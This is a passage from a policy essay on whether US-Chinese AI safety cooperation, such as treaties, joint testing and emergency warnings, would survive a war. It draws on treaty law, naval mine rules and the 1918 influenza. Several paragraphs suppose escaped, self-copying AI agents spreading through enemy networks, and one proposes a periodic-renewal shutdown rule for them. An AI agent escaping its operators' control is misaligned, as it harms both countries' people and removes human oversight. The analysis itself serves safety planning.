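4. In doing so they can consult a list of twelve kinds of treaty whose subject implies that they continue, at least in part.

The list includes treaties on the laws of war, borders, the environment and diplomatic relations, and treaties that establish international organisations. The Commission calls these presumptions rebuttable, so a government can argue against them in a particular case. The list does not mention AI safety, but it would cover a treaty that established an AI safety organisation.

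In practice this secures very little. The articles are not a treaty. Caflisch recounts in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* that the General Assembly took note of them in 2011 and postponed deciding what form they should take. The United Nations' *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, a page last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The articles also cover only agreements that bind states under international law, and the summit texts of September 2026 probably do not.

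A treaty can also remain in force without being carried out. The Commission reprints two letters from January 1948 on what had happened to technical treaties during the Second World War. The American letter said that most were still in force but that the war had ended or suspended "their execution as between opposing belligerents". The British letter agreed and cited the postal and telegraph conventions, whose unions had lain dormant in this way. It added that a technical treaty whose only parties were at war with each other would probably be suspended and then revive, but that no such case had yet arisen. An AI treaty with only the United States and China as parties would be such a case if they went to war.

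Two further articles deal with who started the war. One lets a state defending itself suspend a treaty that interferes with its defense, and both governments would certainly claim to be defending themselves. The other bars an aggressor from suspending a treaty to its own advantage, but it depends largely on the Security Council naming the aggressor, which either country could veto.

The best protection the law offers is a treaty clause that says what happens in wartime. Few treaties have one, and the Commission thought including them was "worth encouraging". It cites an agreement of 1785 in which Prussia and the United States stated that war would not affect their promises of humane treatment. An AI treaty could state that the duty to warn continues in wartime, even if the rest of the treaty is suspended. This would give an official who wanted to send a warning a lawful reason to do so, but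 it could not make an unwilling government respond. Enemies can also make new agreements during a war, through a neutral state if necessary, as they do to exchange prisoners.

### What each safety function needs from the enemy

The consent premise is true of only some kinds of safety work. The table sorts the kinds by how much they need from the other side, with a judgement of how each would fare as a war grew worse.

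| Needed from the enemy | Examples | Limited clash | Long conventional war | Nuclear exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Published methods, a country's own safeguards | Continue | Old publications last, new ones dwindle, and safeguards compete with speed | Only what is already in place |
| Willingness to receive and believe a message | Warning of an escaped agent | Possible | Rare | Very unlikely |
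| Consent and access | Joint testing, inspection | Suspended | Stopped | Stopped |

Suppose first that American and Chinese ships and aircraft fight near Taiwan for a week and then stop. Joint testing would end at once. Britain and Argentina kept meeting about krill during the Falklands War in 1982, but krill, unlike AI, has no military use. A warning might get through, though perhaps not by the direct line. Even in peacetime, in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The two countries' missions to the United Nations would be a useful alternative. Iraqi and Iranian delegates kept attending the same UN meetings while their countries fought in the 1980s.

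Kelly and colleagues, who argue for regular contact before a crisis, write for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The institute also has a project, CATALINK, to build a communications system that could keep working in a conflict. Such a system would solve the problem of cut cables, but it would not help if an official refused to answer.

A war that lasted for years would harm even the safety work that needs nothing from the enemy. American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940, more than a year before their country entered the war. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that the papers had stopped and in 1942 warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. AI researchers would face the same pressure to stop publishing, and the enemy might infer as much from their silence. Methods that both countries had already published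 would remain in use, since nobody can withdraw them.

Naval mines, like AI systems, can escape their owner's control, and the rules for them are an old precedent for safeguards that a country adopts on its own. The Hague Convention of 1907 required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. It also required navies to announce mined areas as soon as military needs allowed. A navy could follow both rules without its enemy's permission. In October 1914 Britain publicly announced a minefield in the southern North Sea, even though German captains could read the announcement too. Compliance was uneven, and drifting mines continued to sink neutral ships.

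An AI agent could follow a similar rule by shutting itself down unless its operators renewed its orders every few hours. Commanders would object that an agent hidden in an enemy network cannot always contact its operators, and that the enemy could make it shut down by cutting the connection. They might still accept the rule for agents that copy themselves, because those are the most likely to damage their own side.

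In a long war, any warnings would probably pass through a neutral body, if one still had access to both sides, and the recipient would suspect a trick. Chinese engineers who received American instructions for removing an AI agent would have to test them first on an isolated machine, which takes hours. They might still run the test if the agent was already in their hospitals' computers and the instructions could save them weeks.

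After a nuclear exchange, power cuts and wrecked data centres would stop many AI agents, and leaders who could still reach each other would try to end the war. The remaining danger would come from military systems that kept operating without orders. Only safeguards put in place before the war could deal with these systems. Examples include keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons and designing weapons to stop when they lose contact with their commanders.

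The sceptics' conclusion is therefore too sweeping, but they can reasonably reply that published papers and national safeguards are not really cooperation once the war has begun, since neither side is dealing with the other. Without those, the remaining disagreement is about warnings, which protect the other country only if its officials believe them.

### Whether a shared danger would force enemies to talk

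Many people who work on AI safety would argue that a misaligned AI threatens both countries, so they would have to deal with it together even as enemies. The argument is serious because governments do talk to their enemies when they have to.

The influenza of 1918 is a discouraging example of enemies failing to cooperate against a shared threat. It spread through the armies on both sides and killed tens of millions of people worldwide. Censors in the warring countries held back the news, while newspapers in neutral Spain reported it freely. Doctors had no vaccine or cure, so the enemies had less to gain from talking than the United States and China might if they faced an AI agent that one of them may know how to shut down.

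A shared danger rarely harms both sides equally. If an escaped AI agent were doing 5 units of damage in the United States and 20 in China, the United States might prefer to let it run. The case for cooperating against a shared danger is strongest when the agent harms both sides about equally and neither can stop it alone.

Both governments would also have to recognise that the danger came from a stray agent, at a time when each expected attacks from the other. The evidence for this would be split between two groups of engineers who were forbidden to speak to each other.

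Even a government that understood the danger might doubt its enemy's motives. The losing side in a war has a strong incentive to claim that a rogue AI is loose and propose a pause in the fighting. Its enemy would want proof it could check itself, and might be much more willing to accept a narrow agreement to remove the AI while the war continued than to accept a ceasefire.

An AI disaster large enough to frighten both governments could still lead them to cooperate, and no historical case is similar enough to rule that out. But contact would come late, perhaps after the agent had been spreading for days, and officials would find it much harder to agree on an intermediary and a message format during a war than before one.
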